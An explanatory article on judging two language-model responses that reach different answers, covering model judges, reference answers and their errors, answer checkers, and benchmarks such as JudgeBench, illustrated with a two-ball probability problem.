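# Comparing reasoning-model outputs side by side: how evaluators judge correctness when two responses reach different answers

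## What it means to judge two responses side by side

Side-by-side judgement is a way of evaluating language models in which a person or another language model compares two responses to the same problem and decides which one is right. Evaluators use it for mathematics, programming, factual questions and other problems whose answers are right or wrong. It is hardest when the two responses reach different answers and the evaluator has no answer key.

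Many of the responses now come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This working is called the reasoning trace, and evaluators often never see it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the pieces of words in which models read and write). OpenAI hides the raw trace but offers a summary on request. Practice varies between companies. According to *Reasoning*, a software documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, some models return their full traces and others return summaries. Correctness depends on the final answer, which is the number, statement, choice or program that a response gives as its solution, separate from the argument for it.

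A response's argument can be much better or worse than its answer, as a small example shows. A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. What is the chance that both are red?

The first ball is red with probability 3/5. If it is, two of the remaining four balls are red, so the second is red with probability 2/4, and the probability that both are red is 3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20 = 3/10. Counting gives the same result, because five balls make ten possible pairs and three of those pairs are all red.

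Response A consists only of "3/10". Response B argues at length that each draw has a 3/5 chance of red, multiplies 3/5 × 3/5 to get 9/25, and repeats its conclusion three times. B's arithmetic is correct, but its answer is wrong because it treats the first ball as if it went back into the bag. A is right, although a reader who judged by visible effort would pick B. A's brevity doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The model may have produced a long hidden trace or none at all, since GPT-5.6 models sometimes skip reasoning entirely on easy prompts, according to UK AISI's page.

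### Judges and verdicts

The judge is whoever decides between the two responses, and a language model in that role is called a model judge. The verdict can be A, B or, where the rules allow it, both, neither or undecided. If there is a reference answer (an answer held to be correct), the judge can check each response against it. Otherwise the judge has only the problem and the responses to work from.

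A pairwise judge sees two responses together and compares them, while a pointwise judge sees one response at a time and scores it or marks it right or wrong. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses both formats. Its pointwise judge gives a probability from 0 to 1 that the final answer is correct. Its pairwise judge names the solution that is more likely to have the correct final answer, or calls a tie. On the bag problem, a good pointwise judge might give Response A 0.95 and, in a separate reading, give Response B 0.05. A good pairwise judge would return "A", which ranks A above B without giving the probability that either is correct.

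The judge may also be a reasoning model, and this seems to help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models as pairwise judges with and without a reasoning step. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a standard test for judges, the largest model's accuracy rose from 77% to 96% when it reasoned first. The smallest still did no better than guessing on some of the harder categories.

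The history of model judges begins in 2023. On 3 May, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better response. The votes were valuable but slow and expensive to collect. A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) systematically studied whether a strong model could replace the human voters. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The paper also described weaknesses that researchers still study, including position bias (favouring a response because it appears first or second) and self-preference (favouring responses the judge itself wrote). The models of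 2023 are now obsolete as judges, but evaluators still use the same format of a question, two responses and a verdict of A, B or tie.

### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of side-by-side judgments is comparing models. Chatbot Arena is now called Arena, and its *How It Works* describes the same anonymous battles, with public leaderboards built from the votes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, lists a test of 220 office-type tasks in which a panel of model judges compares models' work in pairs. The firm converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

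A second use is choosing among several attempts by one model. If a model solves the bag problem eight times and gets 3/10 on some attempts and 9/25 on others, a person or a model has to pick the answer that goes to the user. *V1* (2026) has the model compare its own attempts in a tournament, with extra comparisons for the pairs that are hardest to separate. This method picked better answers than scoring each attempt alone.

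Verdicts also serve as training signals. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, a program marks each attempt 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal because every attempt has the same score. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends these groups to a model judge, which compares the traces two at a time and returns A, B or a tie. A statistical model then converts the verdicts into a reward for each attempt. On competition mathematics and coding, the method beat training with the checking program alone by 7.6% on average.

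The harm from a mistaken verdict depends on how the verdict is used. One error among thousands of votes barely changes a leaderboard. When the verdict selects the answer a user receives, a single error gives that user the worse answer. In training, recurring errors do the most harm because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### Which is right and which is better liked

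Arena's voters choose the response they prefer. When the platform was called LMArena, it told them that they could also call a tie or say that neither response met their standards, and that everyone votes differently. Such votes are a sensible way to learn what people like, but a weak way to check whether a math answer is correct, such as the probability of drawing two red balls.

The two questions are easy to confuse. In their standard instructions for MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Accuracy is only one of these six criteria, so Response B could plausibly win on depth and detail. The 85% agreement with experts therefore shows that GPT-4 predicted the experts' preferences well, and those preferences reflected correctness only as far as the experts noticed it.

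Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) propose a fixed order for judging in *JudgeBench*, a set of difficult response pairs for testing judges. The judge first considers whether each response follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct. Style decides only between responses that pass both steps. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The response "1+1=2" is true, but it should lose to "Barcelona", which is at least an attempt to answer the question. "Barcelona" should in turn lose to "Madrid", even if it is presented in a more appealing style.

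Both responses to the bag problem address the question, so they pass the first step. A wins at the second step, so evaluators don't need to consider B's length. Tan and colleagues warn that people often don't follow this order on hard problems. Paid crowd workers rarely have the expertise and time to check a proof or a program, so they may favour the response that sounds more plausible or is merely longer.

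Some instructions for model judges set a similar priority. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), the judge must not favour longer, more detailed or better-formatted responses unless they are correct. If both responses seem plausible, the judge should prefer the one with clearer, error-free reasoning. That fallback is reasonable, but it can fail when a response reasons clearly about the wrong problem, as B does.

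If the question had added "show your working", Response A would fail at the first step, and a strict reading of the order would rank the wrong answer with working above the right answer without it. That ranking may be fair to the responses as a whole, but it doesn't show which final answer is right, so an evaluator who needs to know that should ask for it separately.

### When the answers differ and neither is right

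A pair of responses is discriminative if exactly one is right, and non-discriminative if both are right or both are wrong. Different final answers do not guarantee that a pair is discriminative. Both responses can be right, since 3/10 and 30% are the same number, and two very different programs can both do the job. More importantly, both can be wrong. Suppose a third response gives 1/10, which is the chance that both balls are blue. Its answer differs from Response B's 9/25, but both are wrong.

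Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 judged two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One response answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct and supported this with the sum 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem without the two responses, it answered $280.

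Non-discriminative pairs are common. They made up almost 58% of the pairs compared in *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), a study of five benchmarks. That figure includes pairs that agree on the right answer, because the study did not only compare responses with different answers. Some evaluators use non-discriminative pairs on purpose. The judge in *The Weakest Link* (2026) compares two solutions that both reach the correct answer and decides which reasons better. Zhou and colleagues' training groups also contain only non-discriminative pairs. In these cases, a verdict of "A" means that A's reasoning is better, not that A is right and B is wrong.

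A simple calculation can roughly estimate how often two different answers are both wrong. Suppose one model is right on 70% of problems and another on 60%, their errors are independent, every problem has one right answer, and the models never give the same wrong answer.

| State of the pair | Bag example | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs whose answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 3/10 and 3/10 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | none |
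| Only the first right | 3/10 and 9/25 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 48% |
| Only the second right | 9/25 and 3/10 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 31% |
| Both wrong | 9/25 and 1/10 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 21% |

The answers differ in 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 58% of pairs (Remeli and Hardt's figure is the same only by coincidence, since it counts something else). Neither response is right in 0.12/0.58, or 21%, of those pairs, so a judge who must name A or B as correct cannot be right about them. The stronger model is right 70% of the time overall but only 48% of the time when the two models disagree, because those pairs exclude the easier problems that both got right.

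If two models have accuracies *p* and *q*, the share of their disagreements in which neither answer is right is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). This share is about 5% when both models are 90% accurate and about 60% when their accuracies are 30% and 20%, so when two responses to a very hard problem disagree, both are most likely wrong.

Real models depart from these idealised assumptions in two ways, with opposite effects. One is that their wrong answers coincide more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. If 60% of the shared failures in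 the table ended in the same wrong answer, those pairs would no longer show up as disagreements, and the 21% would fall to about 9%. Open questions leave more room for different mistakes than four fixed options do, though many models will still make the same tempting mistake, such as putting the ball back.

Models also tend to fail on the same problems, which raises the number of pairs with no right answer. If both models are wrong on 20% of problems instead of 12%, with their accuracies unchanged, and their wrong answers never match, neither response is right in 40% of the disagreements. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the problems they both miss, the share falls back to 21%. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared failures and matching wrong answers together for 38 models on ten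 benchmarks. They counted how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, and rescaled the count so that 0 is what independent errors would produce and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike by their measure, and still 0.086 for the pairs whose writing differed most.

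## Checking both answers against a known answer

When a reference answer exists, the judge finds the final answer in each response, checks whether the two answers really differ, and compares each with the reference. With 3/10 as the reference for the bag problem, the judge can ignore Response B's long argument. The judge can make a mistake at any of these steps, and the reference itself can be wrong.

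### Finding the two answers

Response A contains only its answer, but Response B mentions 3/5 several times before it reaches 9/25, so a program that took the first fraction it found would extract 3/5. Evaluators therefore often ask models to put the final answer in a box, which is mathematical formatting that a program can search for. This can fail when a response has two boxes. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model gave all ten numbers in the reference answer but split them between two boxes, and two of the three checking programs marked it wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

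The judge should then compare the two answers with each other. If one response gives "0.3" and the other "30%", the answers are equivalent. This comparison also helps catch later mistakes. Equivalent answers must both be right or both be wrong, and different answers can't both match a reference that allows only one value. If the verdicts break either rule, at least one of the comparisons was wrong.

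### Strings, symbols and meanings

The simplest checkers compare characters. Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference, so if the reference is "3/10", it rejects "The answer is 3/10". A looser method called "contains" accepts any response that includes the reference. It accepts that sentence, but also "13/100", which includes the characters "3/10". Symbolic checkers parse the answers as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal, so 6/20 matches 3/10. A model judge can instead use the question to assess whether the response and the reference have the same meaning.

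Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checking programs on 4,990 reference answers, rewritten in ways that kept their value. Any rejection was therefore an error, and no human had to judge it. Two of the programs were Math-Verify, a widely used library, with one set to read LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical notation, and the other set to read plain expressions.

| Program | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
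|---|---|---|
| String comparison after removing formatting | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation; fractions and decimals |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Crashes, so no verdict |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

The string program did best partly because about half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. It still rejected a quarter of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 3/10 and 0.3. The cascade accepted every rewrite it could process, but it returned no verdict on any unreduced fraction, such as 6/20. It also accepted some wrong answers. Its numeric test allows a 0.01% difference, so when the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

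Real responses contain these variations in different proportions but cause similar trouble. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three rule-based programs on a reasoning model's answers to math problems. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but on average they accepted only 86% of the right answers. On general science questions, that average fell below 60%. Rules have difficulty matching equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and handling lists and phrases. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a model trained for checking accepted 78.7%. Gemini's verdicts surely include some errors, but probably too few to explain such a large gap.

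Model judges tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to competition problems and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some models also approve responses that contain no answer, such as a single colon. Llama-3-70B approved such responses 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. More recent models are very accurate on short factual answers. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 gave the right verdict at least 97.6% of the time on each of four datasets when the reference was correct.

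### How format errors create false disagreements

Suppose both responses are right and a checker rejects 14% of right answers, as in Huang and colleagues' results. If its errors are independent, it will accept one response and reject the other in 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of such pairs, and each of these will look like a real disagreement. But the errors are not independent, because an answer that is awkward to read in one response is often awkward in the other. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on different attempts at the same problem. With that correlation, about 11% of the pairs would still look like disagreements.

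A program can also reject a right answer because of its format. If Response A gives "3/10." and the program rejects it because of the full stop, both A and B count as wrong and the pair seems to have no winner.

A common remedy is to let a program check first and have a model recheck the answers the program rejects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this raised the share of correct answers that were accepted by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. Li and Goyal (2025) do this in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* with Math-Verify followed by the model DeepSeek-V3. The second check is worthwhile, since Xu and colleagues, whose audit Gupta and Joshi include, found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

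The remedy doesn't catch wrong answers that the program accepts, such as 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It therefore makes sense for an evaluator judging a pair to send the model any case where the two verdicts conflict with a direct comparison of the answers, even if the program accepted both.

### Rules for vague, hedged and missing answers

Some responses are hard to grade even when the judge reads them correctly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) includes the guidelines its human graders followed. If the reference answer is "December 20", the answer "December" is incorrect because it isn't specific enough. "December 20, in Paris" is correct as long as the extra information is true and doesn't conflict with the rest of the answer. Polite phrases around a correct answer don't affect the grade. Graders who are unsure can mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe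 incorrect" for later review.

The grading prompt that Li and Goyal give to DeepSeek-V3 adds rules for mathematics. A range must match the reference range exactly, and a response must list every solution in the reference. The judge must compare answers without solving the problem again. The prompt permits small rounding differences if all the steps of the derivation are correct, a condition that is hard to apply to a response like A, which shows no steps.

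Grading takes more care when a response contains two answers. "Either 3/10 or 9/25" should fail under Thakur and colleagues' guidelines, because the second answer conflicts with the first. "3/10, or 9/25 if the first ball goes back" should pass, since it gives one answer to the question and the extra information is true. If a response contains an argument for 9/25, then corrects it and ends with 3/10, its final answer is 3/10.

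Li and Goyal count a response with no answer as wrong. OpenAI's grading template for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, instead has three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Lee and colleagues describe this template as the de facto standard for grading such questions. A response that says only "I can't tell whether the first ball goes back" would be labeled not attempted. It doesn't beat Response B on correctness, since neither is right. But many users would rather have no answer than a false one, and the third label separates the two.

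Model judges may not apply these rules evenly. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of the underspecified ones, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" instead of Edward VI and Mary I. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but evaluators can easily try a few underspecified answers on whichever judge they plan to use.

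Human graders don't always agree either. Thakur and colleagues' graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on short trivia answers, but longer answers leave more room for disagreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had three experts compare each of 1,994 responses with a reference and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Pairs of experts averaged 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 54 model judges, 27 reached about that level or slightly exceeded it.

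### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers on hard benchmarks are wrong surprisingly often. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all of them using experts and models. It found 668 sound as released, revised 1,143, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. Some revisions changed the question or the worked solution, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Still, on the items with a faulty question or answer, the eight models tested scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after revision.

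The revised set has errors too. For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), experts reviewed 200 questions from the set, excluded 18 as unsuitable, and found that 15 of the other 182 had wrong reference answers. Correcting those answers changed the grades of 11 of the strongest model's responses, all from incorrect to correct.

Reference answers seem especially unreliable in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), the grader rejected answers to 98 of 202 HLE physics questions. Experts then traced 86 of the rejections to faults in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a lower error rate, finding wrong or unphysical reference answers in 16 of 99 HLE physics questions. The rate is probably lower partly because the 16 exclude questions with more than one defensible answer. One excluded question, about metal fatigue, assumes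 a limit of 10 million cycles, although 1 million is equally standard.

Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark this year and removed another 12, which means 42% had errors.

As models improve, a mismatch becomes stronger evidence against the reference. Suppose 8% of references are wrong, close to the rate in *The Missing Primitive*, and that the model errs independently of the reference and never gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right half the time, it is right in only about 7% of the cases where its answer differs from the reference. If it is right 90% of the time, it is right in about 42% of those cases.

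When both responses give the same answer and it contradicts the reference, there is even more reason to check the reference. The reference may still be right, because models often share the same wrong answer. The Leipzig benchmark's question writers corrected four of their reference answers during testing. Three of the corrections matched GPT-5.5 Pro's answer, but in the fourth, both the model's answer and the original reference were wrong.

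When a mismatch looks suspicious, it's best to hold the verdict and have someone solve the problem without seeing the reference or either response. If the reference is wrong, the evaluator should correct it and regrade every response, including those that matched the old version. If experts can't settle the question, it shouldn't count, but it can go on a separate list like Zhai and colleagues' uncertain set.

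Evaluators should apply the same check to a well-argued response that contradicts the reference, without giving it the benefit of the doubt. They should look for the first step where its argument departs from the reference solution. Response B first departs from it on the probability that the second ball is red, and the wording of the problem supports the reference.

Evaluators should also check some references that no response has contradicted. Otherwise corrections can only raise scores, because evaluators never recheck a response that matches a wrong reference.

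### When the judge overrides the reference

A model judge may ignore a reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. To measure this, Lee and colleagues took questions from four factual datasets and replaced each correct reference with a false one. They wrote two candidate answers per question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. Thirteen model judges graded each candidate against each reference. A judge that followed its instructions would accept the candidate that matched the reference it was given, even when that reference was false.

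Many judges did not follow the replacement references. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random answers of the same type in their place. It accepted only 14% of the candidates that matched the false reference. In one example from another dataset, the false reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The candidate answer matched it, but the judge marked it incorrect because the real answer is Shere Khan.

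Reasoning models generally did better. The standard version of Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on the same test, while its reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset. Random replacements are a harsh test, since few real reference answers are as absurd as "Bing Russell". With plausible false answers, which are closer to real benchmark mistakes, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell to 77.1%.

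Changing the prompt helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop on the random SciQ test from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error, which is the right way to test whether a judge follows instructions. But when the reference is wrong, departing from it can produce the right verdict. If the reference for the bag problem were mistakenly 9/25, a judge that followed it would choose B, and one that overrode it would choose A. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge followed the reference or overrode it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking the judge separately whether each response matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong.

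## Deciding between two answers when the right one is not known

Without a reference answer, the judge has to work from the problem itself. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Solve the problem before reading either response.
2. Find the first step at which the two responses diverge.
3. Check that step alone.
4. Test each final answer by putting it back into the problem, running code, or working out what else would have to be true.
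5. Give the verdict.

Judges solve the problem before reading the responses because a judge who has already read a wrong answer may repeat its mistake. GPT-4 repeated such a mistake on Zheng and colleagues' book-buying problem, which it solved correctly when it saw no responses.

### The procedure on two problems

Tan and colleagues give an example in which two responses disagree about the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The channel adds random noise with variance 1 to the sender's signal, and the receiver gets the sum, whose average power can be at most 2. One response gives the capacity as 0.5 bits and the other as 0.7925 bits.

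A judge who solves the problem first would note that the signal and noise are independent, so their powers add up to the output power. The noise accounts for 1 of the 2 units, which leaves at most 1 for the signal. The capacity of this kind of channel is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is signal power and N is noise power. With S = N = 1, the capacity is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

Both responses use this formula and the same noise power, but they use different values of S. One subtracts the noise power from the limit of 2, so S is 1 and the answer is 0.5. The other sets S to 2 and gets ½ log₂ 3 = 0.7925. The judge therefore only has to settle whether the limit applies to the input signal or the output. The problem limits the output, so 0.5 is right. Substitution confirms this, because a signal of power 2 would produce an output of power 3, which is over the limit. The judge can skip the rest of the wrong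 response, including its correct conversion of the logarithm.

In the bag problem, Response A shows no steps, so the judge has to compare Response B with its own solution. The solutions differ at the second draw, where B still uses 3/5. The judge can also check the final answers by counting pairs of balls. There are ten equally likely pairs, so the probability must be a whole number of tenths, and 9/25 would mean 3.6 pairs. B's method also fails on a bag with only one red ball, where it gives a 1/25 chance of drawing two reds.

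Some tests can't show which answer is right. B's method gives 9/25 for two reds, 4/25 for two blues and 12/25 for one of each. These add up to 1, as the correct values do, so checking the total would not expose the mistake. A simulation would expose it, since in 1,000 draws the share of double reds would usually fall within 3 percentage points of 30%, well short of B's 36%. But the judge must write the simulation from the problem, because a program based on B's argument would also put the ball back and give a result near 36%.

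Finding where two responses diverge is harder when they use different methods. If one multiplies probabilities and the other counts pairs, they may have no step in common. The judge can then look for a quantity that can be worked out from both responses, such as the chance of a second red ball, and compare the two values.

The two responses may also share a mistake before they diverge, so both can be wrong even if one handles the disputed step correctly. The judge's own solution can help reveal this, because it will probably match neither answer. But that solution can be wrong too, so the judge should treat it as a third candidate and test it the same way. If it passes and both responses fail, the verdict is "neither". If the judge can't tell which of the three is right, the verdict is "undecided".

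Language models still miss many faulty steps in difficult mathematics. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested models on Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to very hard problems in which people have marked each step right or wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a step as wrong, it was correct 82% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the faults. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure, compared with 73.7 for Opus. Faults should be easier to find when there are two conflicting responses rather than a single solution, because the evaluator can start looking where the two diverge.

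### JudgeBench

To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each pair has one right and one wrong response to the same question. The set has 350 pairs, with 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

Using one model for both responses keeps their style similar, so a judge can't simply pick the one that sounds like a stronger model. It also makes the errors harder to spot. To avoid false disagreements caused by formatting, the researchers had a second model check the automatic grades and discarded any response where it disagreed with the grade.

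Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong, so a judge that picked A or B at random would score about 25%, not 50%.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt asking only for its preference, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first, then analyse both responses and give a verdict. The longer prompt also included an analysis step, so solving first may not account for the whole gain. Scores rose by 6 to 9 points in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but in coding GPT-4o judged one fewer pair correctly. The best judge tested, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on its high setting, scored 80.9%.

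All of these models are now old. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) reports much higher scores for recent ones.

| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | How the two orders count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% | Contradictory verdicts are wrong |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | 56.6% | Contradictory verdicts are wrong |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own answer first | 64.3% | Contradictory verdicts are wrong |
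| o3-mini (high), own answer first | 80.9% | Contradictory verdicts are wrong |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | Average of both orders |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | Average of both orders |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | Average of both orders |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | Average of both orders |

The 2026 scoring rule is more lenient because averaging gives half credit for contradictory verdicts, but this can't account for the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 was wrong in 5.3% of its judgements, so it contradicted itself on at most 10.6% of pairs and would score at least 89.4% under the original rule. The same calculation gives GPT-5.6 with reasoning at least 86.2%. Both figures are above o3-mini's 80.9%. However, the pairs have been public for more than a year and may have appeared in the newer models' training data.

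High scores on JudgeBench don't mean that current models can reliably judge one another, because the benchmark's wrong responses come from GPT-4o and newer models make subtler mistakes. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,352 coding pairs built from the responses of stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs but chose the correct program in only 82% of CodeJudgeBench's. Twelve judges averaged 79% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

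Judges have particular trouble with pairs they wrote themselves. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while the four other judges they tested lost only 1 to 7 points. Much of this is probably because the researchers included a question only if Claude had answered it both correctly and incorrectly, so every pair came from a problem on which Claude was unreliable. Any model is unreliable on a problem where its own attempts conflict, so it is better to have a different model judge them.

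### Judges that reason before the verdict

Recent models also judge better when they reason first. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's JudgeBench accuracy by almost 9 points. The small model Qwen3.5-4B gained more, rising from 65.6% to 84.0%, although the test with reasoning showed the responses in only one order. With reasoning, it took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop, while a similar-sized model that returned a verdict without writing any text took 0.7 seconds.

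Reasoning can still take less computation than other ways of improving a judge. Jayarao and colleagues found that letting a 4-billion-parameter judge reason raised its average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation as a direct verdict. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used 8.2 times as much. On the reasoning questions, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped more than the examples did, but less than letting the judge reason.

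A larger judge isn't necessarily much more accurate when it can't reason before answering. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested two Qwen3 models that had to answer almost immediately. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 61.1% on JudgeBench and the 32-billion version 61.5%. In Jiang and colleagues' coding tests, the 8-billion version with reasoning beat judges of up to 70 billion parameters that were trained specifically for judging but lacked extended reasoning.

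Specialised training can partly make up for a lack of reasoning. In Nandakishore's JudgeBench test, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) reached 76.4% with only 8 billion parameters. Subramanian tested fast decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. The best of them reached 84.6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

A prompt can make a judge without built-in reasoning work through the topic before choosing an answer. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in the explanation, and only then choose a response. This raised its JudgeBench accuracy from 64.6% to 74.0%. Taking the majority verdict from ten attempts raised it to 77.7%, and having the model review the ten attempts raised it to 78.6%. Most of the benefit came from working through the topic, and the last gain amounts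 to only three pairs.

Revising the prompt doesn't always help. *RankJudge* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 deliberated too little before judging pairs of conversations and was substantially less accurate than Opus 4.6. Four revised prompts, including ones that asked for more thinking, did not close the gap. If a judge model keeps answering too quickly, switching models may work better than continuing to edit the prompt.

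### When the judge can't solve the problem

Solving the problem first helps only if the judge gets the right answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Fifteen of the existing reference answers to those 40 questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning, so the researchers corrected them first. Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses.

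Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or not sure. For the finance questions, the graders were the professionals who wrote the questions. The researchers removed the 14% of cases without a clear result, then tested five model judges on 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and if its two decisions contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie.

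Depending on the test, the judges received a human-written reference, their own answer as a reference, or no reference. In two further tests, the reference was a deliberately altered version of the correct solution or a solution to a different question.

Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Suppose a judge and an expert each choose A half the time. They would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so agreement on 93% gives κ = (0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86, and agreement on 58% gives 0.16. Ties make the real calculation slightly different, but these figures show the approximate scale.

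| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

On questions GPT-4o could answer, using its own answer as the reference raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it could not answer, κ was only 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, barely better than chance, but 0.83 with a correct human reference. The main difficulty on those questions was therefore finding the right answer rather than comparing the responses.

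References written by a model also helped the judges. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached a κ of 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed. An unrelated reference gave 0.50, about the same as the 0.46 with no reference. The altered references, which were plausible but wrong, reduced κ to 0.21, so they were much worse than no reference.

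These judges are old, but recent models show a similar pattern. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short answer to each JudgeBench question, then gave those answers to 14 fast decision models. The accuracy of the weakest, Kev-4B, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, and eleven of the 14 reached at least 90%. Nobody had verified GPT-5.6's answers, so the method works only because those answers are usually right.

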